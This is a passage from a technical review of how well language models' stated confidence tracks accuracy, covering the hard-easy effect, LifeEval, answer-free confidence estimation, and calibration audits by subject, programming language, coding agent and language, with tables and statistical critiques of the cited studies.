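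LifeEval avoids the largest artefact in the studies of people. It takes difficulty from life tables, so difficulty doesn't depend on any model's answers. It also measures accuracy as a probability instead of a count of right answers, so a lucky guess can't make a question look easier and the model look underconfident.

The ends of the scale can still distort the result, as they do for people. Suppose the stated figures have random errors with a standard deviation of 17 points, the upper end of the range Merkle took from experiments on people, and any figure below 0% or above 100% is cut off at that limit. A model that should say 9.6% would then average about 13%, and one that should say 92% would average about 88%. This would account for roughly 3 of the 25 points of overconfidence at one year and 4 of the 12 points of underconfidence at 20 years. Rounding matters less, because although chat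 models stated a multiple of 5% in 91% of their replies, rounding to the nearest 5% moves a figure by at most 2.5 points.

Memorization is a more serious problem, because the life tables are public and probably in the models' training data. Michael and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 to read the reasoning in all the replies, including its own, and judge whether it drew on specific values from the tables. Claude found strong evidence of this in 22% of replies, weak evidence in 27% and none in 51%. The table compares the slope on all replies with the slope on those that showed no sign of using the life tables.

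| Model | Type | Slope, all replies | Replies with strong evidence of the tables | Slope, replies with no evidence | Number of replies with no evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 0.05 | 72% | 0.05 | 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 0.09 | 71% | 0.08 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 0.18 | 0% | 0.18 | 692 |
| o3 | Reasoning | 0.19 | 50% | 0.41 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 0.19 | 35% | 0.24 | 261 |
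| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 0.33 | 0% | 0.26 | 483 |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 0.60 | 0% | 0.60 | 706 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 0.78 | 1% | 0.77 | 709 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 0.87 | 7% | 0.88 | 238 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 0.94 | 10% | 0.90 | 252 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 1.00 | 0% | 0.99 | 731 |

The three models that used the tables most often gave so few other replies that their slopes without the tables are unreliable. The best evidence comes from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, which hardly ever used specific values and whose confidence still followed difficulty much more closely than GPT-4o's. The difference between reasoning and chat models is therefore probably real, though this conclusion is based largely on two models from one company. At the other extreme, Claude Haiku 3's confidence averaged 80% and did not change with difficulty.

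The difficulty of LifeEval questions is also unusually obvious, since it is harder to guess an age at death to within one year than to within 20. The chat models were given this radius but made little use of it. Claude Sonnet 3.7's confidence followed difficulty well on LifeEval, but on the logic puzzles it stated 81% confidence and solved 42%.

### High-school, college and expert questions

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) used the educational level of questions as the measure of difficulty. They used nine sets of questions, covering physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert level. The high-school and college questions came from MMLU, and the expert questions came from GPQA, which was written by people who had or were working toward a PhD. The models tested were GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024.

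These levels don't depend on the models' answers, but they are designed for people and only loosely match how hard the questions are for the models. GPT-4o answered 96% of college biology questions correctly and 72% of high-school physics questions. All three models did about as well on college biology as on high-school biology. The expert questions were harder for every model in every subject.

When GPT-4o answered questions and stated its confidence in each answer, its average ECE rose from 12 points on high-school questions to 20 on college questions to 37 on expert questions. Its average accuracy fell from 82% to 74% to 49%.

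Xu and colleagues suspected that producing an answer interferes with judging how likely it is to be right. In their method, answer-free confidence estimation, the model first sees ten questions and estimates how many it could answer correctly, without answering any. A separate prompt then asks for the answers. For comparison, they also gave the models a quiz that asked them to answer ten questions and estimate their score in the same reply. The table shows the average ECE over the nine sets, recalculated from the results for each set.

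| Model | Confidence in each answer | Score out of ten, with answers | Score out of ten, without answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 17.9 | 13.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.2 | 38.7 | 13.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 27.0 | 24.7 | 14.5 |

The paper's column of averages appears to swap the figures for GPT-4o and Claude. It lists a 58.4% reduction in GPT-4o's average ECE with the answer-free method, but that is Claude's improvement. GPT-4o's ECE fell by 43%.

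GPT-4o's confidence also followed difficulty more closely. Across the nine sets, its estimated score rose by about 5 points for every 10-point rise in accuracy when it answered the questions in the same reply, and by about 8 points when it did not. Luck slightly affects this calculation because it uses the accuracy the model achieved, but accuracy ranged from 38% to 95%, far more than luck could produce. GPT-4o remained overconfident on all nine sets, so it showed the hard-easy effect's overconfidence on hard questions but not its underconfidence on easy ones.

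The other two models became worse calibrated on easy questions. On college biology, where Llama was right 90% of the time, the answer-free method raised its ECE from 1 point to 17. Most of that error must be underconfidence, because a model with 90% accuracy can be overconfident by at most 10 points on average. Claude's ECE on the same set rose from 4 to 17. The method seems to lower both models' confidence on easy questions as well as hard ones, which helps only where they were already overconfident.

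### Is a score out of ten comparable with confidence in one answer?

When a model estimates its score on a group of questions, errors in its confidence on single answers can cancel out. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of answering each of ten questions correctly, and it gives 90% confidence to five answers and 50% to the other five. Its ECE is 20 points. If it instead estimates its score on the whole group as 7 out of 10, its ECE is zero.

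The quiz with answers is therefore the fairer comparison for the answer-free method, since both ask for a score out of ten. For GPT-4o, 5.3 of the 9.9 points of improvement came from switching to a score out of ten, and the rest came from not answering. For Llama, most of the improvement came from not answering, and for Claude, all of it did.

Group size matters too. Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-4o with groups of five and reported no substantial difference, but the average ECE of the answer-free method rose from 13.2 to 17.2 points. The ECE of the version with answers rose from 17.9 to 23.5, about the same as for confidence in each answer. The coarser scale of a score out of five may explain some of this. They did not test the method on single questions, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit would remain for a user who asks one question at a time.

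The paper also tests the method on 100 short factual questions from SimpleQA. When GPT-4o stated its confidence with each answer, that confidence averaged 87%, and 31% of the answers were right. With the answer-free method, its confidence averaged 25% and 36% of the answers were right, so it went from extremely overconfident to moderately underconfident. The paper reports an ECE of 6 points for the answer-free method, which can't be correct, because ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, and that gap is 11 points here.

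### Evidence that confidence follows difficulty

Godoy (2025), in *Alvorada-Bench*, reached the more favorable conclusion that confidence was well calibrated. Twenty models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek answered 4,515 multiple-choice questions from five Brazilian university entrance exams, with three styles of prompt. With each answer, the model rated its confidence and the difficulty of the question from 0 to 10. Answers in the most confident categories were right more than 90% of the time, accuracy fell steadily as confidence fell, and the models were less confident on questions they rated as harder.

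In these results, the models' confidence helps to separate right answers from wrong ones, but we can't tell whether it is calibrated at each level of difficulty, because Godoy pooled the exams and did not report the signed gap between confidence and accuracy separately for easy and hard questions. Average accuracy was 86% on the national exam and 61% on the entrance exam of a military engineering institute, but the engineering exam supplied only 3% of the questions, so even 20 points of overconfidence on it would change the pooled gap by less than 1 point. The difficulty ratings also came from the same replies as the confidence ratings, so their agreement may only mean that each reply is consistent with itself.

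Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, measured a question's difficulty for one model independently, as the share of the other models in a group of eight that got it wrong. On two sets of 500 competition mathematics problems, this measure correlated moderately with human difficulty ratings (0.35 and 0.54).

Bao and colleagues then compared several signs of uncertainty with difficulty. One was how often a model changed its answer when the researchers reworded the problem, translated it into Chinese or rearranged the answer options. This inconsistency had a correlation of 0.53 to 0.56 with difficulty. Solution length had a similar correlation, at 0.49 to 0.57, while the average uncertainty in the model's token probabilities had a much weaker one, at 0.24 to 0.26. Among problems the model had solved, the correlation fell to about 0.14 for token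 uncertainty but stayed near 0.5 for inconsistency and solution length.

A model's behavior can therefore contain information about difficulty that is mostly absent from its token probabilities. By Merkle's condition, a score whose correlation with accuracy is 0.25 would have to vary four times as much as accuracy does to avoid the hard-easy effect. Bao and colleagues did not report signed gaps, so their results suggest why confidence might respond too little to difficulty but don't show how large the resulting errors are.

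### Irrelevant details in an economics exam

A question can also be harder than it looks. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, wrote 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with and without a red herring, an irrelevant passage (median 37 words) that didn't change the correct answer. Thirty-eight models answered both versions five times, with and without a request to explain the answer. The red herring lowered average accuracy by 12 percentage points, from 59%, and 37 of the 38 models did worse.

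Each problem serves as its own comparison, so the design changes how hard a problem is without changing its subject or format. Each model rated the difficulty of every problem from 1 to 10 in a separate conversation, without solving it, and the table groups the problems by the rating each model gave the clean version. Despite the paper's title, Akimitsu never asked the models for their confidence, so the experiment does not measure calibration.

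| Model's own rating | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, with red herring | Drop (points) | Never solved in the clean version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest quarter | 67% | 49% | 18 | 14% |
| Second quarter | 68% | 53% | 14 | 13% |
| Third quarter | 59% | 49% | 10 | 20% |
| Hardest quarter | 38% | 32% | 6 | 42% |

The red herring did most harm on problems that the models considered easy. This is partly because a model that never solves the clean version of a problem can't do worse with the red herring, and such cases are three times as common in the hardest quarter as in the easiest. When Akimitsu removed them, the relationship between difficulty rating and harm weakened and was significant only at the 10% level. It was no longer significant after Akimitsu also removed problems that a model had solved less than 20% of the time. There is strong evidence that the red herring does harm, but only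 modest evidence that it does more harm on problems that look easy.

The difficulty ratings were also a poor guide to accuracy without any red herring. Their correlation with accuracy was only −0.19, and accuracy was about the same in the two easiest quarters. Adding the red herring made the problems harder, but the average rating fell slightly, by 0.18 points. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but the ratings clearly did not rise. If a model's confidence depends on how hard a question looks, a misleading detail should lower accuracy without lowering confidence. The trivia questions that Gigerenzer and colleagues blamed for human overconfidence have the same effect.

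### Models released in 2026

No published experiment appears to have measured the confidence of a model released in 2026 while varying difficulty independently of its answers. Several tests include models from that year, but they compare different kinds of question or cover only hard questions.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A quarter of the questions were meant to be unanswerable without having seen a particular object or event, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The hard-easy effect would predict overconfidence here, but the stronger models were underconfident. They gave their answers 25%, the chance of a random guess among four options, and were right more often than that. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four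 kinds of question. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was slightly underconfident on the unanswerable questions but severely overconfident on questions about physical situations and about the exact wording of books. Unanswerable questions resemble LifeEval in that a model can see why they are hard.

Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, compared standard tasks with harder ones across 12 slightly older models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash. The models' stated confidence was almost always too high. Larger models were less overconfident on the standard tasks, but even the largest remained very overconfident on the hard ones. The researchers also asked the models to rate the effort each task took, and converted the ratings into estimates of success, with lower effort giving a higher estimate. These estimates were less overoptimistic than stated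 confidence, especially on the hard tasks. The standard and hard sets contain different tasks, so they differ in more than difficulty.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question answering, compared answers based on clean and buried evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90% or more. In that range, it averaged 98% confidence in both conditions and was right 83% of the time with clean evidence and 81% with buried evidence. Burying the evidence hardly changed accuracy in that range, so the comparison can't show how confidence responds to difficulty, but confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 15 points even with clean evidence.

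The most extreme overconfidence appears on open problems in mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and give a probability for each. After they removed problems that were badly stated or that others had already solved, 87 remained. The model's average confidence was 62%, and it settled nine, or 10%.

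| Stated probability | Conjectures | Mean confidence | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 53% | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62% | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72% | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 83% | 38% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90% | 0% |

Selecting problems by the model's confidence would not make a calibrated model look overconfident, since it would still settle half of the problems to which it gave 50%. But asking for 100 problems above that threshold may have encouraged the model to raise its probabilities until it had enough. Its ranking was still useful, since a conjecture it settled had a 71% chance of having received a higher probability than one it failed to settle. All the conjectures were very hard, so the study doesn't show whether the same model would be underconfident on easy mathematics.

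## Benchmark audits by subject and knowledge domain

An audit by subject takes a benchmark with subject labels, such as MMLU, and computes the signed gap between confidence and accuracy for each subject. The analyst then has to check whether the gaps differ by more than chance would produce, and whether difficulty alone explains the remaining differences. A model whose confidence barely responds to difficulty will look worst calibrated in the subject with the hardest questions.

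### Real differences and luck

Let $\Delta_s$ be the signed gap in subject $s$ and $\text{SE}_s$ its standard error, which is the standard deviation of confidence minus outcome divided by the square root of the number of questions. Subtracting the variance that luck alone would produce gives an estimate of the real variance between subjects:

$$\tau^2 = \operatorname{Var}(\Delta_s) - \text{mean}(\text{SE}_s^2).$$

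A result near or below zero gives no evidence that calibration differs by subject.

Sampling error can make a model look miscalibrated in its worst subject even when it isn't. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) reports the average and worst-topic error across 39 MMLU topics. If a perfectly calibrated model gave 80% confidence to every answer and faced 250 questions in each of 39 topics, its worst topic would typically appear to be about 6 percentage points off.

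Chance can produce much of an apparent pattern across medical specialties. Testoni and Calixto (*Mind the Gap*, 2025) tested ten open models on exam questions from eleven specialties. For three of the models, they also built sets of answer options that should contain the right one 90% of the time. The table compares the six common specialties, which have about 145 questions each. The last column gives the standard deviation that sampling alone would produce.

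| Model | Lowest coverage | Highest coverage | Standard deviation across specialties (points) | Expected from luck (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 83.3% (infectious diseases) | 89.7% (obstetrics and gynecology) | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 91.0% (gastroenterology) | 96.5% (pediatrics) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 86.2% (infectious diseases) | 92.4% (cardiology, pediatrics) | 2.4 | 2.5 |

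The differences between specialties are about as large as chance would produce. Testoni and Calixto single out infectious diseases as a weakness of OpenBioLLM, a model trained on medical text, but it missed the target there by only five or six questions. Llama's shortfall is real, since its coverage over all 870 questions was 85.5%, but there is no evidence that the shortfall is larger in some specialties than in others.

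Other audits rest on even fewer questions. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorted Claude Opus 4.5's answers to prediction-market questions into eleven categories and concluded that models struggle with cryptocurrency, which had eleven questions, and with science and technology, which had one. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examines medical questions on which language models all gave the same answer. Its error rates are 14% in cardiology, based on six wrong answers, and 17% in hematology, based on five.

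### Nine subjects on MMLU-Pro

*I-CALM* (2026) reports a larger audit. The researchers tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on 7,870 questions in nine subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten answer options. They asked each question ten times with each of five prompt wordings, and for each wording took the most common answer and the median confidence. The table shows averages across the five wordings.

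| Subject | Questions | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence (points) | ECE, token probability (points) | Implied mean stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 717 | 80.8% | 13.1 | 14.3 | 94% |
| Economics | 844 | 74.7% | 11.0 | 9.8 | 86% |
| Psychology | 798 | 73.8% | 18.7 | 22.9 | 92% |
| Math | 1,351 | 73.2% | 21.2 | 20.0 | 94% |
| Computer science | 410 | 67.7% | 25.5 | 28.2 | 93% |
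| Physics | 1,299 | 62.7% | 29.7 | 29.3 | 92% |
| History | 381 | 57.2% | 33.5 | 38.8 | 91% |
| Engineering | 969 | 41.4% | 47.9 | 32.3 | 89% |
| Law | 1,101 | 39.0% | 46.3 | 27.5 | 85% |

Economics and biology have the lowest ECE for stated confidence, and engineering and law the highest. This spread is far beyond luck, because the standard error of each subject's gap is only 1 to 3 points. (The paper prints narrower margins for economics, engineering, law and math, apparently because it counts the ten repetitions of a question as separate evidence.)

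The results give only ECE, which doesn't show whether the model was overconfident or underconfident. In engineering and law, ECE is larger than accuracy, which underconfidence alone can't produce because confidence can't fall below zero. The last column estimates mean confidence in each subject as accuracy plus ECE, assuming the model was overconfident throughout. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a newer test, supports this approximation. All eight of its models were overconfident on average on MMMU-Pro, a set of exam questions with images. Claude Sonnet 5, the best calibrated, had a gap of 10.1 points between mean confidence and accuracy, and an ECE of 10.8.

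On this reading, GPT-4o mini's accuracy varied by 42 points across subjects, while its confidence varied by 9. Confidence rose by only about 1 point for every 10-point rise in accuracy, so accuracy alone accounts for about 96% of the variance in ECE between subjects.

The ranking of subjects also depends on the kind of confidence measured. By token probability, history is the worst subject and law is in the middle, although the paper describes the order as the same for stated confidence and token probability. One rewording of the prompt raised the token-probability ECE for law from about 24 points to 41, an increase larger than the difference between most pairs of subjects.

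### Is it the subject or the difficulty?

Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to every answer, and gets 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right in every subject. If three-quarters of the biology questions are easy, its accuracy in biology is 80% and its gap (confidence minus accuracy) is zero. If only a quarter of the law questions are easy, its accuracy in law is 60% and its gap is +20 points. The difference comes entirely from the mix of easy and hard questions, because in both subjects the gap is −10 points on easy questions and +30 on hard ones.

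An analyst can separate the two explanations by sorting questions into levels of difficulty, computing the gap $\Delta(s,k)$ for subject $s$ at each level $k$, and averaging with the same weights $w_k$ for every subject:

$$\Delta_s^{\text{matched}} = \sum_k w_k\,\Delta(s,k).$$

With equal weights, both subjects in the example have a matched gap of +10. If a problem specific to law raised the gap on its hard questions to +40, its matched gap would be +15. As in the studies of people, the difficulty levels should come from an independent source, such as other models' answers.

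No one appears to have done this with signed gaps in an audit by subject, but published tables allow rougher comparisons. Xu and colleagues tested three sciences at three educational levels, so some pairs of question sets from different subjects have similar accuracy. The table uses the confidence each model stated with its answer.

| Model | Question set | Accuracy | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
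| GPT-4o | High-school physics | 72.0% | 20.6 |
| GPT-4o | Expert biology | 68.6% | 20.1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | High-school physics | 48.7% | 40.9 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Expert biology | 47.1% | 39.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | College chemistry | 56.0% | 29.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | Expert biology | 54.3% | 29.9 |

There is almost no difference in calibration between subjects where accuracy is similar. The evidence is limited because the expert biology set had only about 70 questions, enough to measure accuracy to within about 11 percentage points.

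The MMLU-Pro results suggest that subject affects calibration a little. Economics, psychology and math have almost the same accuracy, 73% to 75%, but their ECE ranges from 11 to 21 points. The 10-point difference between economics and math is too large to be chance. It implies that GPT-4o mini stated about 94% confidence in math and about 86% in economics, without being right more often in math.

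Older results on question types fit the same pattern. In *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025), making questions easier changed calibration far more than the type of question did. The paper tested six models on SimpleQA's 4,326 short factual questions. Average ECE was 72 points for questions about dates, numbers and people, and 64 for questions about places, which the models answered relatively well. When the right answer was offered alongside three wrong ones, these averages fell to between 22 and 32 points. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 35% to 73%, and its ECE over all questions fell from 45 points to 4.

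Distinguishing subject from difficulty matters most to a developer who wants to correct the model's confidence. If difficulty explains the calibration gaps between subjects, correcting confidence by subject will still leave the model overconfident on the hard questions within each subject and underconfident on the easy ones.

### Law and current models

Overconfidence in law persists in newer models. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested GPT-6 Luna on 1,000 questions that asked it to pick a court's holding, the legal rule that decided a case. When none of the listed holdings was correct, the model still picked one 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 91% in those picks. Its ECE was 29 points, against 7 and 8 for two specialized decision models on the same questions. The test covers only law, and questions without a correct option can mislead a model in any subject, so the result doesn't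 show that the model is worse calibrated in law than elsewhere.

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) uses the high-confidence error rate, the share of all cases in which a model is wrong and rates its confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10. The paper notes that this rate doesn't measure calibration. For a model that always rates its confidence at 9, it equals the model's error rate, so comparing subjects by this measure would mostly rank them by difficulty.

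### Where confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones in 33 models from 2025 and 2026. Each model answered up to 1,500 MMLU questions, 250 from each of six groups of subjects, and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than chance.

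The average was highest for applied and professional subjects such as law, medicine and accounting (75%) and lowest for formal reasoning and natural science (about 66%). Difficulty doesn't explain this ordering in any simple way, because the applied group had the lowest accuracy, 83%. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) similarly found that, on the trivia questions in TriviaQA, confidence was least informative about correctness in science and technology for all four models tested.

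These results are compatible with the poor calibration in law on MMLU-Pro. A model that assigns 95% confidence to its right answers and 85% to its wrong ones separates them perfectly, but it is badly overconfident if most of its answers are wrong.

The ordering holds only on average across many models. Cacioli split the questions at random and compared each model's profile across the six groups between the two halves, and the median correlation was only 0.16. The typical model made 20 errors per group, too few to compare groups within a single model.

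Data processing can also create a spurious profile. In the first version of Cacioli's paper, GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, looked unusually bad at separating right answers from wrong ones, with a score of 53%. But the software had found no confidence figure for 980 of the model's 1,500 answers and had filled in 50 for each. Without those answers, the score was 80%.

### Programming languages

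*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) treats each programming language as a domain. The Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of people with little skill to overrate themselves. The researchers gave six models, from the small Mistral 7B to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, multiple-choice questions about 37 languages. They averaged each model's stated confidence over the questions about a language. They also measured relative confidence by asking a model which of two questions it was more confident of answering. They then used a rating system like the one for chess players to turn many such choices into a score for each question, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

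The models were more overconfident in languages where they did poorly, typically rare ones such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon. In Python and JavaScript they were better calibrated or even underconfident. Less accurate models were also more overconfident. Sampling noise is a minor concern for COBOL, which had 1,000 questions, but Ceylon had only 90, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points.

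The paper's statistics for this pattern are weaker than they look. It reports rank correlations of 0.68 to 0.80 between a language's rarity and "perceived performance", but that term means the model's confidence, not the signed gap between confidence and accuracy. Another analysis defines overestimation as stated minus relative confidence and finds that it is higher where models perform better, the opposite of the paper's main claim. Relative confidence is only a ranking on an arbitrary scale, so subtracting it from a probability, or subtracting accuracy from it, doesn't measure calibration. The same analysis also lists identical correlations and p-values for the 37 languages and the six models. The p-value, about 0.00000002, is impossible for a rank correlation across six models, which can't have a p-value below about 0.003.

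The finding about rare languages is plausible, but the study can't show whether rarity has an effect beyond difficulty. Popularity rankings don't depend on the models' answers, but models have seen less COBOL than Python, so they get more COBOL questions wrong. If their confidence were nearly constant across languages, that difference in accuracy would produce the whole pattern. A better test would set the same programming problems in every language and compare the signed gaps between confidence and accuracy at equal accuracy.

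### Predicting whether an agent will succeed

An audit can also group results by the system under test. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) studied a separate predictor that watches a coding agent work and, to save money, stops the run once the predictor is at least 95% confident that the agent will succeed or fail. The data came from ten agents attempting 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding test. Cao tested the predictor on each agent after training it on the other nine.

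Agents differ in how often they succeed, which distorts confidence learned from other agents. To allow for this, Cao shifted the log-odds of each success prediction by $\ln r$ and of each failure prediction by $-\ln r$, where

$$r = \frac{\pi_{\text{test}}/(1-\pi_{\text{test}})}{\pi_{\text{train}}/(1-\pi_{\text{train}})}$$

and $\pi$ is the share of runs that succeed, for the tested agent and for the training agents. The correction uses the tested agent's actual results, so it can diagnose an error but not prevent one in advance.

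| Group of stopped runs | Number | Gap before correction (points) | Gap after correction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents, predicted success | 2,465 | +1.9 | +1.7 |
| All agents, predicted failure | 357 | +10.6 | +4.2 |
| GPT-5 mini, predicted success | 235 | +18.6 | +14.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus, predicted failure | 61 | +11.5 | +11.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, predicted failure | 41 | +11.1 | +10.5 |

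The pooled gaps are 1.7 and 4.2 points, but three gaps within the pooled data are much larger. GPT-5 mini accounted for 10% of the predicted successes but 39% of the predicted successes that failed. The pooled failure gap looked worse before correction mainly because of another agent, Gemini 3 Pro. All its runs in the test data succeeded, so the predictor was wrong about all 25 that it stopped as failures.

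Cao then tested whether such errors were widespread. For each of the 45 pairs of agents, Cao trained one predictor on the other eight agents and used it to score both. The median difference between the two agents' gaps was 1.8 points for success and 3.9 for failure, both below the 5-point threshold that Cao had set in advance for evidence of broad differences. Large errors persisted for only two agents. GPT-5 mini's success gap had a median of 13.8 points across nine versions of the predictor, and Claude Opus 4.6's failure gap had a median of 11.1 points across eight. These versions aren't independent evidence about the agents, because they all scored the same runs. Resampling the tasks gives a range of 12 to 16 points for GPT-5 mini and 5 to 15 for Claude Opus 4.6.

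Neither error clearly reappeared on TerminalBench, which tests command-line work. The predictor never became confident enough of GPT-5 mini's success to stop a run. For Claude Opus 4.6, the gap was 6 points, with a margin of error from −11 to +26.

### Crude labels and memorized questions

Grouping questions by subject may miss important differences in calibration. Cacioli measured how well the confidence of the 33 models separates right from wrong answers in each subject, then correlated these scores between subjects across models. The average correlation was 0.17, both for subjects in the same group and for subjects in different groups. Medical questions can be sorted by specialty or by task, and Testoni and Calixto found that procedures were harder for most models than definitions. An average for a specialty can therefore hide a gap within one kind of task.

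A benchmark subject may also contain faulty questions. All ten models in the medical study scored between 57% and 88% in biomedical engineering, but only between 27% and 35% in speech-language pathology, where guessing would give 25%. Scores this close to chance may mean that the answer key is partly wrong, in which case a calibrated model would look extremely overconfident.

Questions that appeared in the training data cause the opposite error. Suppose a model has memorized 30% of the questions in a subject, gets 60% of the others right, and gives 75% confidence to everything. Its accuracy on the benchmark is 72%, so its confidence is only 3 points too high, but on new questions from the same subject it would be 15 points too high. If memorization varies by subject, so will this effect, and an audit could rank subjects by how widely their exam questions have circulated online.

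MMLU is becoming too easy to reveal much about the strongest models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash answered 95% of Cacioli's questions correctly, so their average overconfidence can't exceed 5 points. With 250 questions per subject, the margin of error is nearly 3 points, and reducing it to 1 point would take about 1,800 questions per subject.

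## Benchmark audits by language and dialect

Audits by language have an advantage over audits by subject, because translation keeps the questions the same. A law question and a biology question differ in many ways besides subject, but a Tamil question and its English original ask for the same thing. If a model does worse in Tamil, the cause is the language or the translation. Let $\Delta\text{acc}$ and $\Delta\text{conf}$ be the changes in accuracy and mean confidence from English to the other language. The signed gap then grows by

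$$\Delta\text{conf} - \Delta\text{acc},$$

which is positive when confidence falls less than accuracy. Most audits have instead published the ECE for each language, which leaves out the direction of the error.

### Models tuned in English and tested elsewhere

Ahuja, Sitaram and colleagues (2022) did the first systematic audit in *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models*. They fine-tuned two models, mBERT and XLM-R, on English examples of four classification tasks and tested them in other languages. Both models had been pretrained on text in about 100 languages. When XLM-R judged whether one sentence follows from another, its ECE was 7 points in English, 13 on average in the other languages and 19 in Swahili. For mBERT on the same task, the ECE in Thai was 45 points. ECE differed between English and the average of the other languages in seven of the eight pairings of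 model and task.

On three of the four tasks, XLM-R's ECE was higher for languages with less pretraining text and for languages whose grammar differs more from English. These two factors overlap, and each task covered at most 15 languages, so the data can't separate their effects. Recalibrating with a temperature fitted only to English answers cut XLM-R's average ECE on the sentence task from 13 to 7 points.

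### Eight model families and over 100 languages

*Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the audit to models that generate text. It used two sets of human-translated multiple-choice questions: a version of MMLU with 1,000 questions in each of 15 languages, and Belebele, a reading test in 122 language variants. The table shows the average ECE on the MMLU questions.

| Model | ECE in English (points) | ECE in other languages (points) |
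|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 4.6 | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek | 9.1 | 26.2 |
| Mistral | 23.9 | 34.2 |
| Phi | 20.5 | 27.1 |
| Aya | 20.7 | 26.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.8 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3 | 12.1 | 13.7 |
| Olmo3 | 28.7 | 27.2 |

The difference in ECE between English and other languages is largest for LLaMA3 (here the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1). It is much smaller for Qwen3, which Alibaba pretrained on 119 languages, than for its predecessor Qwen2.5, pretrained on 29. Olmo3 is the only model with a higher ECE in English than in other languages, and the difference is slight. For Qwen3, Olmo3 and Phi, the margins of error for English and for the other languages overlap.

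Zhou and colleagues also compared LLaMA3's results on Belebele with each language's share of pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. Languages with more web text had better Brier scores (a rank correlation of −0.59) and confidence that better separated right answers from wrong ones (0.66). But both measures tend to improve when a model knows a language better, so neither correlation is specific to calibration. ECE did not always improve with more web text. In Lao, LLaMA3 was right only 33% of the time, but its ECE was 2 points because its confidence was also low. In Japanese and in one of the two written forms of Chinese, which have far more web text, its ECE was about 30 points.

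### Checking the direction of the error

According to Zhou and colleagues, LLaMA3 is underconfident outside English, while Aya, which Cohere built for multilingual use, is overconfident in every language. An appendix gives LLaMA3's mean confidence in each language, so readers can compare the signed gaps with the ECE.

| Language | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Signed gap (points) | Reported ECE (points) |
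|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61.2% | 58.8% | −2.5 | 4.6 |
| French | 51.3% | 41.5% | −9.8 | 13.9 |
| German | 44.4% | 33.8% | −10.6 | 25.8 |
| Japanese | 43.0% | 24.0% | −19.0 | 28.4 |
| Swahili | 32.2% | 31.5% | −0.7 | 23.8 |
| Chinese | 23.1% | 23.2% | +0.1 | 41.9 |

LLaMA3 was underconfident by about 7 points on average over the 14 other languages, but its reported ECE is much larger. In German, its mean confidence was 34%, 10.6 points below its accuracy, but its ECE was 25.8 points. About 18 points of that ECE come from confidence levels where the model was underconfident, and about 8 from levels where it was overconfident.

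The Chinese figures contradict each other. An answer's error can't exceed one minus its confidence if it is right, or its confidence if it is wrong. LLaMA3's mean confidence was 22.2% on right answers and 23.6% on wrong ones, so the largest possible ECE is

$$0.231 \times 0.778 + 0.769 \times 0.236 = 0.361,$$

or 36 points, below the reported 42. Zhou and colleagues attribute the high ECE to accuracy below chance with confidence clustered at a similar level, but that would make the ECE close to zero.

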